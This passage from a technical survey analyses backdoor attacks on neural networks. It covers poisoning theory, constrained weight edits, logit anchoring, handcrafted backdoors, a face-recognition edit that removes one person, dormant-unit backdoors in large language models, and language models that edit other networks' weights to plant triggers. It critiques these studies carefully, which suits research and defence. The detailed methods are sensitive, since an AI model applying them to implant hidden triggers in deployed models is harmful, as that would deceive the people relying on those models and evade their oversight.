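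Two statistical studies support the advice about low-variance triggers, though both concern training on poisoned data from the start. In *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023) assume that the attacker adds the same vector to every triggered input. They count an attack as successful if the model's error on both clean and triggered inputs shrinks as fast, with more training data, as the error of a model trained on clean data. When the clean inputs in each class follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, the best trigger of a given length points in the direction of least variance, and its length has to grow roughly with √(ln n), where n is the number of training examples. If the clean inputs don't vary in some direction, a trigger of any length in that direction succeeds.

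The last result holds for unlimited data and a flexible enough model. Real photographs have no perfectly blank corner, so a trigger there needs some strength. When Wang, Kundu and colleagues put a faint square in the corner of CIFAR-10 images, the backdoor worked on 87% of triggered images at a pixel value of 15 out of 255 and 99% at 30.

Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, proved that the direction of least variance is also the most damaging for linear classifiers trained with a squared loss, when the number of features is comparable to the number of training examples. A ResNet-18 trained on two CIFAR-10 classes showed the same pattern. They also found that, with the test-time trigger held fixed, attack success rose to a peak and then fell as the training trigger grew stronger. A feature with a very large value in training needs only a small weight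 to produce the target label, and that weight has too little effect when the trigger is weaker at test time. By the same reasoning, an attacker who can use a strong trigger every time needs only a small edit.

Zhang, Lyu and colleagues use two earlier results about gradient descent to explain why training stops at the nearby solution. The time training takes to reach a minimum grows exponentially with the minimum's distance from the starting weights, and the time it takes to leave grows exponentially with the depth of the surrounding basin. Training should therefore find a nearby minimum early and stay there. The argument is plausible but not rigorous, and the distances of 2.1 and 44.1 fit it.

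### Fixing the labels of chosen inputs

A limit on the weights leaves open which answers change. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Fault Sneaking Attack*, instead name the inputs that an edit has to protect. Their attack has no trigger. The attacker has R images, chooses wrong labels for S of them, and wants the other R − S to keep their correct labels. The edit is the solution of

min [D(δ) + G(θ + δ)]

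D measures the size of the edit, either as the number of changed parameters or as the L2 norm. G has one term for each of the R images:

c · max(maxⱼ≠ₜ zⱼ − zₜ, 0)

Here zⱼ is the logit of class j, t is the label that the image should have after the edit, and c sets the importance of the image. If the logits are 2, 1 and 0 and the attacker wants the second class, the term is c × (2 − 1), and it reaches zero when the second logit equals the first. For a protected image, the term stays at zero as long as the correct class has the highest logit, so the logits can change considerably if the label doesn't.

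The count in D rules out ordinary gradient descent, so Zhao and colleagues use the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), which keeps two copies of the edit. In each round, it first adjusts one copy to reduce D. The version that counts parameters sets every change below a threshold to zero and leaves the rest as they are, while the L2 version shrinks all the changes by the same factor. It then adjusts the other copy to reduce G without moving far from the first. Finally, it adds the remaining difference between the copies to a running total, which pulls them together in later rounds.

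The experiments edited the last layer of two small classifiers, one for handwritten digits (99.5% accuracy) and one for CIFAR-10 (79.5%). When relabelling one digit image and protecting nine others, the version that limits how many parameters change altered 1,026 of the layer's 2,010 parameters. The L2 version altered 1,431, but its edit had less than half the L2 norm. The experiments don't compare the two versions' accuracy on other images, so they don't show which kind of limit has fewer side effects.

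They do show how the damage depends on S and R. The table gives accuracy on the whole test set after the edit.

| Images relabelled (S) | Digits, R = 50 | Digits, R = 1,000 | CIFAR-10, R = 50 | CIFAR-10, R = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.2% | 98.7% | 57.7% | 78.5% |
| 4 | 64.7% | 98.1% | 44.9% | 77.5% |
| 16 | 29.7% | 96.9% | 18.3% | 76.4% |

Relabelling a single digit while protecting 49 others reduced accuracy by 14.3 percentage points. With 999 protected images, the loss was 0.8 points, compared with 3.86 for an earlier attack that also relabelled one image. Relabelling more images reduced accuracy further at every level of protection shown here, but the loss stayed small when the relabelled and protected images totalled 1,000. However many images Zhao and colleagues tried to relabel, only about ten changes succeeded. They describe this limit as the network's tolerance for such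 faults, though they tested it only on the last layer of these two networks.

When S was 4 or less, protecting more digit images tended to reduce the number of changed parameters. Zhao and colleagues reason that a model with more answers to preserve has to stay more similar to the original. But adding conditions can't make the smallest possible edit smaller. So the algorithm must have missed smaller edits when it had fewer images to protect, unless it left some conditions unmet when it had more.

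### Logit anchoring

The logit anchoring method of Zhang, Lyu and colleagues is stricter, because it penalises any change in a clean input's logits, even one that leaves the label alone. If εₖ = z′ₖ − zₖ is the change in the logit of class k, the anchoring loss for one clean input is the squared logit distance:

L_anchor = Σ εₖ²

Training minimises a weighted average of the ordinary loss L on clean and poisoned examples and the average anchoring loss on the clean ones:

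(L + λL_anchor) / (1 + λ)

With λ = 2, the anchoring loss has two thirds of the weight. It needs only a record of the original model's logits, not correct labels.

A small anchoring loss also limits the KL divergence between the old probabilities pₖ and the new ones qₖ. Adding εₖ to each logit multiplies pₖ by e^εₖ and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Putting this into the definition of KL gives

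KL(p‖q) = log(Σ pₖe^εₖ) − ε̄

where ε̄ = Σ pₖεₖ is the average logit change, weighted by the old probabilities. For small changes, e^ε is approximately 1 + ε + ε²/2, which leads to

KL(p‖q) ≈ ½ Σ pₖ(εₖ − ε̄)² ≤ ½ Σ pₖεₖ² ≤ ½ Σ εₖ²

The first inequality holds because the average squared deviation from a mean is never larger than the average square, and the second because no probability exceeds 1.

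For example, suppose an edit changes the logits from (2, 1, 0) to (2.2, 0.9, 0). The probabilities go from 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 to 0.723, 0.197 and 0.080. The squared logit changes add up to 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.05, so the bound is 0.025, and the true KL divergence is 0.008.

The bound that Zhang, Lyu and colleagues call tight can be halved. By Hoeffding's lemma, KL is at most one eighth of the squared gap between the largest and smallest logit change. This is at most ¼ Σ εₖ², or 0.0125 in the example. The halved bound also holds for changes of any size, while the published one covers only small changes.

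On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, the average squared logit distance after poisoning-based tuning is 0.678 and the average KL divergence is 0.684. The stronger bound rules out this pair of values if the distance is a sum over classes, as the paper defines it. The reported distances are probably averages over classes, in which case they aren't comparable between data sets with different numbers of classes.

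Zhang, Lyu and colleagues also show, for a linear model, that the rise in average clean loss is approximately the average of Σᵢⱼ pᵢpⱼ(εᵢ − εⱼ)²/4. This sum equals ½ Σ pₖ(εₖ − ε̄)². So for small edits to a linear model at its minimum, the rise in clean loss and the average KL divergence are nearly equal, and anchoring limits both.

An edit can change the label on an anchored input only if another class gains at least as much on the leading class as the size of its lead. When the squared changes in the outputs add up to a, no class can gain more than √(2a) on another, so the label cannot change if the lead is larger than that. In the example, √(2 × 0.05) is about 0.32 and the lead is 1, so no edit with that anchoring loss could have changed the label.

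### Anchoring against the other penalties

Zhang, Lyu and colleagues compared anchoring with poisoning-based tuning and three penalties on the weights. The first was the Lagrange method's L1 penalty. The second was an L2 penalty, λ times the squared distance from the original weights, which they used as a softer form of the limit in Garg and colleagues' method. The third was elastic weight consolidation (EWC), a technique for training one network on several tasks in turn. EWC multiplies each weight's squared change by an estimate of how sharply the clean loss curves in that weight, so it penalises changes less in directions where the loss is flat.

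The first table is for CIFAR-10 with 640 images. Half of the training data was poisoned.

| Method | Attack success | Clean accuracy | KL divergence | Consistency | L2 distance moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning-based tuning | 97.63% | 93.58% | 0.071 | 0.697 | 1.51 |
| L2 penalty | 93.48% | 93.68% | 0.063 | 0.729 | 0.88 |
| EWC | 95.20% | 93.81% | 0.059 | 0.739 | 1.42 |
| Lagrange method | 97.67% | 93.89% | 0.055 | 0.752 | 1.45 |
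| Logit anchoring | 97.28% | 94.41% | 0.014 | 0.859 | 1.33 |

The L2 penalty kept the weights closest to the original and weakened the backdoor most, but it improved consistency only slightly. Anchoring moved the weights 1.5 times as far as the L2 penalty did, but reduced the KL divergence to a fifth of the baseline's. With the full training data, the anchored model's weights moved slightly further than the baseline's (2.23 against 2.11), yet its consistency was higher (0.822 against 0.739).

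The runs that started from random weights show even more clearly that a model's outputs can get closer to the clean model's while its weights move farther away. When Zhang, Lyu and colleagues added matching the clean model's logits to the backdoor training, the distance between the two models' weights rose from 44.1 to 49.5, but consistency rose from 0.547 to 0.674.

The next table covers all five data sets, again with only 640 images or 64 texts. It shows the share of test answers that changed between right and wrong, calculated as before.

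| Data set | Poisoning-based tuning | L2 penalty | EWC | Lagrange method | Logit anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.4% | 3.0% | 2.9% | 2.7% | 1.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 7.6% | 6.9% | 2.8% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 15.6% | 15.5% | 15.7% | 16.2% | 13.4% |
| IMDB | 17.8% | 15.6% | 12.9% | 12.2% | 11.4% |
| SST-2 | 6.3% | 5.9% | 6.2% | 5.6% | 5.4% |

Anchoring changed the fewest answers on every data set. Its advantage was large on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and modest on Tiny-ImageNet. On SST-2, the difference was only about two sentences. On IMDB, however, the Lagrange method had a lower KL divergence than anchoring, 0.534 against 0.702.

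The text results also vary a lot between runs. In five repeated runs on IMDB, the anchored model's clean accuracy averaged 89.38%, well above the 84.85% in the main comparison. The baseline averaged 79.70%, so anchoring clearly beats plain tuning. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues didn't do repeated runs for the other penalties, so a difference of one or two points between those penalties and anchoring on IMDB means little.

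Two of the competing methods may also have been weaker than necessary. The L2 baseline leaves out the part of Garg and colleagues' loss that trains the edited model to copy the original's predictions, so the comparison doesn't test anchoring against their full method. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues' version of EWC divides each curvature estimate by the sum of all the estimates, multiplies the result by 0.9 and adds 0.1. In a network with millions of weights, nearly every share of that sum is tiny compared with 0.1, so for almost every weight the formula as printed amounts to an L2 penalty at a tenth of the strength. It therefore hardly tests whether favouring flat directions helps.

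The results also depend on what the edited model is trained to match. When Zhang, Lyu and colleagues trained it to match the logits of a different ResNet-34, clean accuracy reached 94.52%, slightly higher than with anchoring, but consistency was only 0.742. The other network was just as good on average but made different mistakes. Anchoring both the network's internal activity and its logits also gave lower consistency, 0.702 or 0.773 depending on how they averaged the layers. They suggest that such a strong constraint interferes with learning the backdoor.

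They recommend choosing the λ that maximises the sum of clean accuracy and attack success. A larger λ preserves more of the old outputs until the backdoor starts to fail, so an owner who cares more about side effects could choose a higher value. On CIFAR-10, the selected λ was 2 with 640 images but 0.05 with the full training data. The smaller λ may be why consistency was lower with all the data (0.822) than with 640 images (0.859).

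### Inputs outside the anchoring set

The bounds on KL and on changed labels apply only to inputs whose anchoring loss has been computed. On other inputs, an edit can still change the outputs, as the linear classifier illustrates. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so a linear classifier has 3,072 weights for each class. Fixing a class's scores exactly on 640 images imposes at most 640 conditions on those weights, which leaves at least 2,432 independent directions in which an edit can move them without changing any of those scores. A new image is certain to keep its score only if it is a weighted sum of the anchored images. Some methods for editing language models use the same algebra to preserve chosen stored associations exactly.

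The outputs for inputs outside the anchoring set must be free to change, because triggered inputs are among them and need different outputs. A guarantee that covered every possible input would rule out the backdoor.

The evidence that anchoring protects new inputs of the same kind is statistical. The consistency scores come from test images that weren't in the anchoring set, so on CIFAR-10 anchoring 640 images clearly helped to protect thousands of others. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues also found that consistency improved with more training data. But a small set can fail to protect similar inputs. Zhao and colleagues' edit to the digit classifier lost more than 14 points of accuracy when it had only 49 images to protect, even though the test images were ordinary digits like those.

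An edited model may also have to handle inputs unlike any in the anchoring set. *RL's Razor* (2025) found that when a model is trained on a new task, the KL divergence between the old and new models, measured on that task, predicts how much the model forgets about old tasks. In one experiment, a small network learned to classify both handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, then trained further on the digits alone. The more its outputs on digits changed, the more it forgot about clothing. The relation was the same for supervised training and for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own answers.

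This gives some reason to hope that when outputs change little on one kind of input, they also change little on others, but this is an observed regularity, not a guarantee. It also applies poorly to a backdoor, because the new task consists of triggered inputs, and the edit succeeds only if the outputs on those change a great deal. Anchoring on film reviews could keep the answers to clean film reviews nearly constant without putting any bound on what the model does with a legal contract.

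## Setting weights without training

In the review classifier from the first section, raising the weight on "cf" to 20 added a backdoor without changing any clean score. Choosing that value required no training, only knowing that the weight acts only when "cf" is present and that a very hostile review has a logit of about −10. Few weights in a deep network have such a clear role, so anyone choosing new values by analysis must first find or create a part of the network that responds to the trigger and little else.

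### Handcrafted backdoors

Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021), in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, made such parts in image classifiers. They start from the fact that one neuron can compute simple logic. Take a neuron that outputs its weighted sum if the sum is positive and zero otherwise, and suppose its inputs are always 0 or 1:

- With two inputs, weights of 1 and a bias of −1, the output is positive only if both inputs are 1 ("and").
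- With the same weights and a bias of 0, it is positive if at least one input is 1 ("or").
- With one input, a weight of −1 and a bias of 1, it is positive only if the input is 0 ("not").

A chain of such neurons can test for any pattern of bright and dark pixels, so one could use it to write a backdoor into an untrained network. In a trained network, the original task already depends on the neurons, and repurposing them can ruin accuracy on ordinary inputs.

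Hong and colleagues therefore look for neurons that the network can spare. They set each neuron's output to zero in turn and measure accuracy on a hundred or more sample images. In their convolutional networks, removing any one of about 90% of the filters reduced accuracy by no more than 5%.

Next, they compare each spare neuron's output on clean images with its output on the same images with the trigger. They fit a bell curve to each set of outputs and define the separation as 1 minus the area that the two curves share. The separation ranges from 0, when the neuron can't distinguish the two kinds of image, to 1, when it distinguishes them perfectly. Even for the best neurons in a trained network, the two curves usually overlap a lot. If such a neuron fed the target label directly, many clean images would set off the backdoor too.

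The remedy is to strengthen the trigger's signal from layer to layer. In a hypothetical example, a neuron in the second layer adds the output of one trigger-sensitive neuron to the outputs of many others. The trigger-sensitive neuron's output averages 0 on clean images and 1 on triggered ones, with a standard deviation of 0.15 on both. The sum of the other outputs has a standard deviation of 1 and does not depend on the trigger.

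| Weight on the trigger signal | Gap between clean and triggered averages | Standard deviation | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.01 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.10 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.80 | 0.99 |

Only the weight on the trigger signal has to grow. Multiplying all the incoming weights by 10 would not improve the separation, because the gap and the spread would grow together. Hong and colleagues raise the weights on the trigger signal until the separation exceeds 0.99, then do the same in the next layer. In the last layer, they raise the weights that connect these neurons to the target label's logit.

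They also lower each chosen neuron's bias until its average weighted sum on clean images is between one and three standard deviations below zero. The sum is then negative on most clean images, so the neuron outputs zero. If the sums follow a bell curve, about 16% of clean images still produce some output at one standard deviation, and about 0.1% at three. They do this to help the backdoor survive later fine-tuning, but it should also reduce side effects, since a neuron that outputs zero can't change an answer.

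Convolutional layers allow a shortcut, because a filter responds most strongly to image patches that resemble its own weights. Hong and colleagues therefore replaced a few spare filters with copies of the trigger pattern. For the deeper networks, they instead adjusted the trigger's pixels by gradient steps until a later layer responded strongly to it. This version still changes no weights by gradient steps, but it requires optimising the trigger, so the editor can no longer choose it freely.

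In the main experiments, the networks assigned the planted label to at least 96% of triggered images. The table shows five of the thirteen combinations of network and trigger. SVHN is a set of photographed house numbers.

| Classifier and trigger | Accuracy before | Poisoning: clean accuracy | Poisoning: attack success | Handcrafted: clean accuracy | Handcrafted: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
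| Handwritten digits, checkerboard | 97% | 97% | 100% | 94% | 100% |
| SVHN, fully connected, square | 81% | 74% | 93% | 81% | 96% |
| SVHN, convolutional, random pattern | 89% | 89% | 98% | 86% | 99% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, watermark | 92% | 94% | 100% | 92% | 100% |
| Faces, watermark | 98% | 98% | 97% | 99% | 99% |

Hong and colleagues report that clean accuracy fell by less than 3%, although their rounded figures include drops from 97% to 94% and from 89% to 86%. Handcrafting left clean accuracy lower than poisoning did in seven of the thirteen combinations, equal in four and higher in two. Hong and colleagues don't report how many individual answers changed. For the digit classifier in the table, the accuracies before and after handcrafting are consistent with anything from 3% to 9% of answers changing.

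The clearest advantage of the handcrafted edits was that they needed little data, between 50 and 250 images. On CIFAR-10, 50 images were enough for a 100% success rate, whereas poisoning needed at least 1,000 training images for a comparable rate. Most edits took a few minutes on a laptop, though editing the face classifier took about an hour. The sample images came from the test set, which may slightly inflate the results.

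Hong and colleagues also tested for accidental triggers, a side effect that accuracy on clean images doesn't measure. These are patterns other than the intended trigger that a network responds to, and they are common in networks trained on poisoned data. To find them, the researchers altered clean images until the network's prediction changed, cut out the resulting 4 × 4 patch and pasted it into every test image. Among fully connected networks, the patches produced the target label on 44% to 97% of images in poisoned networks and 13% to 19% in handcrafted ones. With ten classes, a patch with no effect would do so on roughly 10%.

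The difference was smaller in convolutional networks. The patches worked on 47% and 44% of house-number images after poisoning, compared with 23% and 20% after handcrafting. On CIFAR-10 there was hardly any difference. So handcrafting sometimes reduced ordinary accuracy more than poisoning did, but the handcrafted networks reacted less to patterns nobody had chosen.

On images altered to fool the classifier, a handcrafted CIFAR-10 network was right 62% of the time and a poisoned one 15%. The comparison has no figure for the original network, so it is unclear whether the handcrafted edit made the network more robust or poisoning made it less so. If poisoning reduced robustness, the handcrafted network may simply have kept the original's behaviour.

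### Removing one person from a face-recognition system

A face-recognition system has to compare people who weren't in its training data, so it can't have one output for each person. Instead, the network turns each photograph into a vector, and the system matches two photographs to the same person if the angle between their vectors is below some threshold. Vectors from photographs of one person point in similar directions, while those from photographs of two different people are usually almost perpendicular.

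Zehavi, Nitzan and Shamir (2023), in *Facial Misrecognition Systems*, edited a face-recognition network so that it no longer recognised one chosen person. Their method, which they call weight surgery, requires some photographs of that person but no photographs of anyone else and no gradients. It also needs no separate trigger, because any ordinary photograph of the chosen person produces the error.

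Let x be the average direction of the person's vectors, scaled to length 1. The edit removes from every vector v its component along x:

v′ = v − (x·v)x

Geometrically, this is a projection onto the plane perpendicular to x. For example, if x is (0, 0, 1), the projection sets the third number of a vector to zero.

| Person | First photograph | Second photograph | Angle before | Angle after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
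| Chosen person | (0.20, 0, 0.98) | (0, 0.20, 0.98) | 16° | 90° |
| Somebody else | (0.98, 0.20, 0) | (0.98, 0, 0.20) | 16° | 12° |

With a threshold of 45°, both pairs match before the edit and only the second pair matches after it. The chosen person's vectors were close together because they all had a large component along x. Without it, only the small differences between the photographs remain, and these point in unrelated directions. The other person's vectors are similar because of their first number, which the projection doesn't change.

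The vectors are the output of a final layer that multiplies its inputs by a matrix W. The projection is also a multiplication by a matrix, so it can be built into the layer by replacing W with

W′ = W − x(xᵀW)

This edit normally changes every weight in the layer but affects the output in only one direction, which counts somewhat against the argument that sparse edits are the safe ones.

The formula for v′ also gives the side effects. An image's vector changes by exactly its component along x. Let θ be the angle between two photographs of some other person, and suppose that both vectors rise at an angle φ above the plane perpendicular to x. If θ′ is the angle after the edit, then

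1 − cos θ′ = (1 − cos θ) / cos²φ

Zehavi and colleagues edited a version of FaceNet, which produces vectors of 512 numbers. A random direction in 512 dimensions has an average squared component of 1/512 along x, so for a typical stranger 1 − cos θ grows by about 0.2%, which will almost never push a pair over the threshold. The growth is 7% for somebody whose vectors lie 75° from x (φ = 15°) and 33% at 60° from x, so the damage falls mainly on people whose vectors are close to the chosen person's.

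Zehavi and colleagues removed 100 randomly chosen people, one at a time, in each of four settings, which paired two versions of FaceNet, trained on different collections of faces, with two sets of test pairs. In the harder set, SLLFW, the pairs of different people look alike.

| Test pairs | Training data | Chosen person's pairs rejected | Accuracy on other people, before | Accuracy on other people, after |
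|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFW | VGGFace2 | 97.41% | 99.35% | 99.32% |
| LFW | CASIA-WebFace | 97.67% | 98.30% | 98.33% |
| SLLFW | VGGFace2 | 99.48% | 94.85% | 94.69% |
| SLLFW | CASIA-WebFace | 99.53% | 92.75% | 92.68% |

The largest average loss was 0.16 percentage points. But these averages don't separately measure the loss for people whose vectors lie closest to x, for whom the formula predicts the most harm. The lookalikes in SLLFW resemble each other, but not necessarily the person the edit removed.

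One network can hold several such edits. When Zehavi and colleagues removed ten celebrities, one after another, the system still rejected at least 96.39% of each one's pairs. Accuracy on other people fell from 99.35% to 98.87%, which means that errors rose by about three quarters, from 65 to 113 in every 10,000 comparisons. Removing ten directions also removes every combination of them, so more people's vectors lie close to a removed direction.

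A variant makes the network match two people to each other. It removes the direction x₁ − x₂, the difference between their average directions, which sends both averages to the same midpoint. The merged group's vectors are then more spread out relative to their length. If the two people started out perpendicular, the squared distance between two photographs of the same person doubles, and some pairs exceed the threshold. Zehavi and colleagues compensate by stretching the space by a factor of about 1.4 along the shared direction. A larger factor would make the match more reliable but distort other people's vectors more.

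With this correction, the system matched photographs of Morgan Freeman with photographs of Scarlett Johansson 98.47% of the time, and its accuracy on other people was 99.33%. For random pairs of people, the rate was 94.82% on LFW and between 67% and 78% on SLLFW, where the threshold is stricter. These rates cover only comparisons between the two people, not whether photographs of the same person still match, which the doubled distance makes less certain.

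### Little-used units in language models

A large language model has far more units to spare than a small image classifier. In the Microsoft study *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) call a unit dormant if silencing it barely changes the model's predictions on ordinary inputs. They silenced 128 dormant units in each of two models, with 8 billion and 27 billion parameters, and the average KL divergence from the original model stayed below 0.001.

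Editing fewer than ten of these units was enough to plant a triggered response. In one version of the edit, a formula sets all the new values. The published side effects in the next table come from another version, which also applies a few hundred gradient steps to only the edited weights, so it is partly analytic and partly trained.

| Model | Units edited | Examples used | Attack success | Leakage | Average KL on clean inputs |
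|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 23 | 98.80% | 0% | 0.0180 |
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 2,405 | 99.70% | 0% | 0.0022 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 23 | 51.00% | 0% | 0.0026 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 2,393 | 83.70% | 0% | 0.0024 |

Leakage is the share of test runs without the trigger in which the planted response still appears. It was zero in every case, but finding no leaks in n runs only limits the true rate to about 3/n or less, at 95% confidence. For example, a thousand runs without a leak would not rule out a rate of 0.3%. Leakage also includes only complete planted responses, so it does not measure other changes to the answers.

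The KL column covers those other changes. A standard inequality limits the average total variation, the share of probability that moves from some tokens to others, to at most √(KL/2). The limit is 9.5% for the first row and 3.3% for the second, but the true figures could be much lower. However, a few tokens can dominate an average KL. The second row's 0.0022 could come from a KL of 2.2 at one position in a thousand and none elsewhere, which is enough to cut a token's probability from 100% to 11%.

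Using more examples reduced the side effects on Nemotron to about an eighth and hardly changed the success rate. On Qwen, it raised the success rate from 51% to 84% without increasing the KL on clean inputs. In both models, silencing 128 units had a smaller effect than editing six or seven, so most of the measured disturbance probably comes from the edited units' new activity rather than the loss of their old function.

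Zeng and colleagues also report that the edited Qwen model scored close to the original on two benchmarks, AIME (mathematics competition problems) and Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks). An owner who relied on such scores would have no reason to suspect the edit, but a detector can often find traces of it in the weights.

### Language models as editors

Claude Code, a coding agent running the language model Claude Opus 4.5, found the central idea of the dormant-unit edit in February 2026, and the researchers then developed and tested it. By November, several groups were using language models to do all of the editing.

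Setting a network's weights without training is called weight-space programming. Rikiya Takehi, Jayden Teoh, Alex Zhang and Omar Khattab, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, introduced it in a blog post on 2 November 2026. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) summarises their definition as a general-purpose language model reading and writing another network's weights directly, guided by a description in ordinary language, with no optimiser or gradient descent.

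IT之家's *MIT 研究者提出「权重空间编程」*, a report on a Chinese technology news site, describes their best-known example, in which GPT-6 Astra repaired Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model that tended to repeat itself when it answered mathematics questions. In a first sample, 85 of the model's 96 answers reached the length limit of 32,768 tokens. Astra traced the repetition to a signal that two of the model's layers were adding, and weakened it by changing 131,072 of about 800 million weights.

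| Qwen3.5-0.8B | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 7.9% | 48.1% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 13.8% | 67.1% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 21.0% | 62.3% |
| Mathematics answers cut off at the length limit | 93% | 33.1% |

The edit changed only 0.016% of the weights, but it had large side effects. It targeted mathematics, yet the score for following instructions tripled. The fault affected the model's behaviour in general, and so did correcting it. The improvement was presumably welcome, but the example provides little evidence about whether such an editor can change one response and leave the others alone.

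The same method barely helped Gemma 3 270M, a model that seldom repeated itself, raising its MATH-500 score from 6.8% to 7.7% at best. According to IT之家, the researchers concluded that such an edit can remove an obstacle to an ability the model already has, but can't necessarily create a new ability.

While working on the repair, Astra could also run the small model on practice problems for up to 50 rounds, so it is hard to say how much of the result came from reading the weights. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* warns that an edit that improves a benchmark may come from search rather than understanding. It also reports that in the original experiments, the editor couldn't tell from the weights alone which of two language models was sycophantic (inclined to flatter its users), but could once it had access to their attention patterns.

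Fazl Barez, an AI researcher at Oxford who was not involved in the work, has another explanation for the successes. In Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another’s brains*, he suggests that the editor probably learned the skill from training on accounts of earlier experiments in which people did the same thing.

### Five editors and three networks

Wang and colleagues set stricter rules for their backdoor experiments. They gave each of five language models a trained network's weights and a plain-language description of the backdoor. The editing models could choose their own method, but they had no examples from the task and could not run the network or compute its gradients. They could look up public reference material when editing the two image classifiers, and inspect the vocabulary when editing the language model. They received no test results, so they had no chance to correct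 mistakes.

The first target was a classifier of handwritten digits with about 235,000 parameters. The second was ResNet-18, trained on CIFAR-10, and the third was Qwen2.5-0.5B, fine-tuned to sort news articles into four subjects. The trigger was a white patch in the lower right corner of an image or the word "flag" at the end of a news article.

| Editor | Digits: weights changed | ResNet-18: attack success | ResNet-18: clean accuracy | News: attack success | News: clean accuracy |
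|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | – | 1.29% | 91.96% | 0.94% | 94.79% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 6 | 100% | 90.53% | 100% | 94.50% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 913 | 100% | 83.54% | 0.88% | 94.45% |
| Kimi-V3 | 1,052 | 100% | 85.83% | 0.94% | 80.73% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 8,475 | 100% | 69.47% | 3.45% | 75.52% |
| Tencent Hy4 | 1,179 | 1.29% | 91.60% | 0.99% | 94.75% |

On the digit classifier, all five got the planted label on every triggered image and kept clean accuracy at 94.99%, whether they changed six weights or 8,475. The editors probably used weights that multiply the dark corner pixels, which would explain why the number of changes didn't affect accuracy.

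The instructions for the digit classifier also required unchanged behaviour when white pixels appear elsewhere in the image. The published measures cover only clean images and images with the correct trigger, so they don't show whether the editors met that condition. Hong and colleagues' experiments with accidental triggers suggest that it is worth testing.

Four editors succeeded on ResNet-18, but their edits had very different side effects. DeepSeek's edit changed the fewest weights, 29,769, but reduced clean accuracy by far the most. Astra's changed nearly three times as many, 83,407, and reduced it the least. In this case, accuracy alone is enough to show that DeepSeek's edit switched more answers between right and wrong, at least 22.5% of them compared with at most 17.5% for Astra's.

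Astra's edit also compares well with poisoning-based tuning of the same network, which gave a clean accuracy of 90.67% and an attack success rate of only 94.58%. It compares less well with the dynamic method from 2021, which kept the accuracy of a different ResNet-18 intact and changed only 500 weights, though with access to the training data and gradients. Without data, an editor may find a path through the network for the trigger but cannot measure what other signals use that path.

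Only Astra succeeded on the news classifier, so it was the only one to succeed on all three networks. Kimi's and DeepSeek's edits to the classifier produced no working backdoor and lowered clean accuracy by 14 and 19 percentage points. Sol's and Hy4's edits also failed but lowered it by less than half a point, even though they changed 1.4 million and 11.3 million weights, compared with Astra's 119,300. The number of weights changed did not predict whether an edit worked or how much it reduced accuracy.

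Astra's successful edit also had a small side effect, raising the share of clean non-sports articles that the classifier mislabelled as sports from 0.70% to 0.95%, or from about 28 to 38 of the 3,990 in that test. Some of those articles may contain "flag" by chance, since it is an ordinary word. Counting them would show whether the backdoor was responding to its trigger or to something broader.

Astra made a similar edit to the original Qwen model, before any fine-tuning on news. Clean accuracy rose from 72.70% to 73.40%. This unintended gain means that the edit changed the model's answers on at least 53 of the 7,600 test articles.

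The table contains one returned model for each editor and target. Wang and colleagues didn't have complete records of attempts, so they can't say how often a new request would succeed or how often an editor would refuse. A second request to the same editor might produce a better or worse edit, so the ranking of the five editors is uncertain. The tests of the news classifier lack an instance-wise measure and cover only its choice among four labels. The classifier is built on a general language model, whose other abilities could have suffered without affecting any number in the table.

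Two of the editing cases suggest how the editors worked but don't prove it. In notes on an edit to Qwen, Sol proposed that the model could recognise the trigger partly by its fixed position at the end of the article. If so, the same word in the middle of an article might have no effect. Wang and colleagues point out that the notes don't establish whether the edit worked this way.

### How reliable such editors are

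Broader tests suggest that Astra's success on a language model is still unusual. *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) tests language models on 42 tasks that involve reading, repairing, writing or compressing the weights of other networks. The best models could read small networks and write working control programs as weights without running them. They could not yet patch language models, and they could not tell an impossible edit from a difficult one. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.535 out of 1 overall. GPT-6.1 Sol attempted 38 of the tasks and scored 0.568 on them, compared with 0.546 for Opus on the same tasks.

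An editor that can't recognise an impossible edit may keep changing weights and return a damaged network that still lacks the new behaviour, much as Kimi and DeepSeek did with the news classifier. A careful editor would return the network unchanged if it saw no way to add the behaviour.

Editors do better when they can test their work. In *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026), the editor received a language model's weights, sixteen examples of a task with the expected outputs, and the exact format of the test. It could run the model at most fifty times but could not compute gradients. The experiments covered six tasks, four editors and three families of language models, and measured side effects separately.

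The edits usually left general language modelling unaffected, but the new behaviour didn't carry over to other wordings of the prompt. This would hardly matter for a backdoor with a fixed trigger, but it can be a serious drawback for a patch, since a dialogue system that has learned to answer "happy new year" should also respond properly to "wishing you a happy new year".

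## Editing the associations stored in language models

GPT-6 Astra and the other automated editors had to work out what a network's weights did before changing them. Researchers who edit facts in language models start instead from the hypothesis that one kind of weight matrix stores associations. If this is true, a formula gives the least disruptive change that adds an association and predicts how far every other association will shift.

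### A matrix as a store of keys and values

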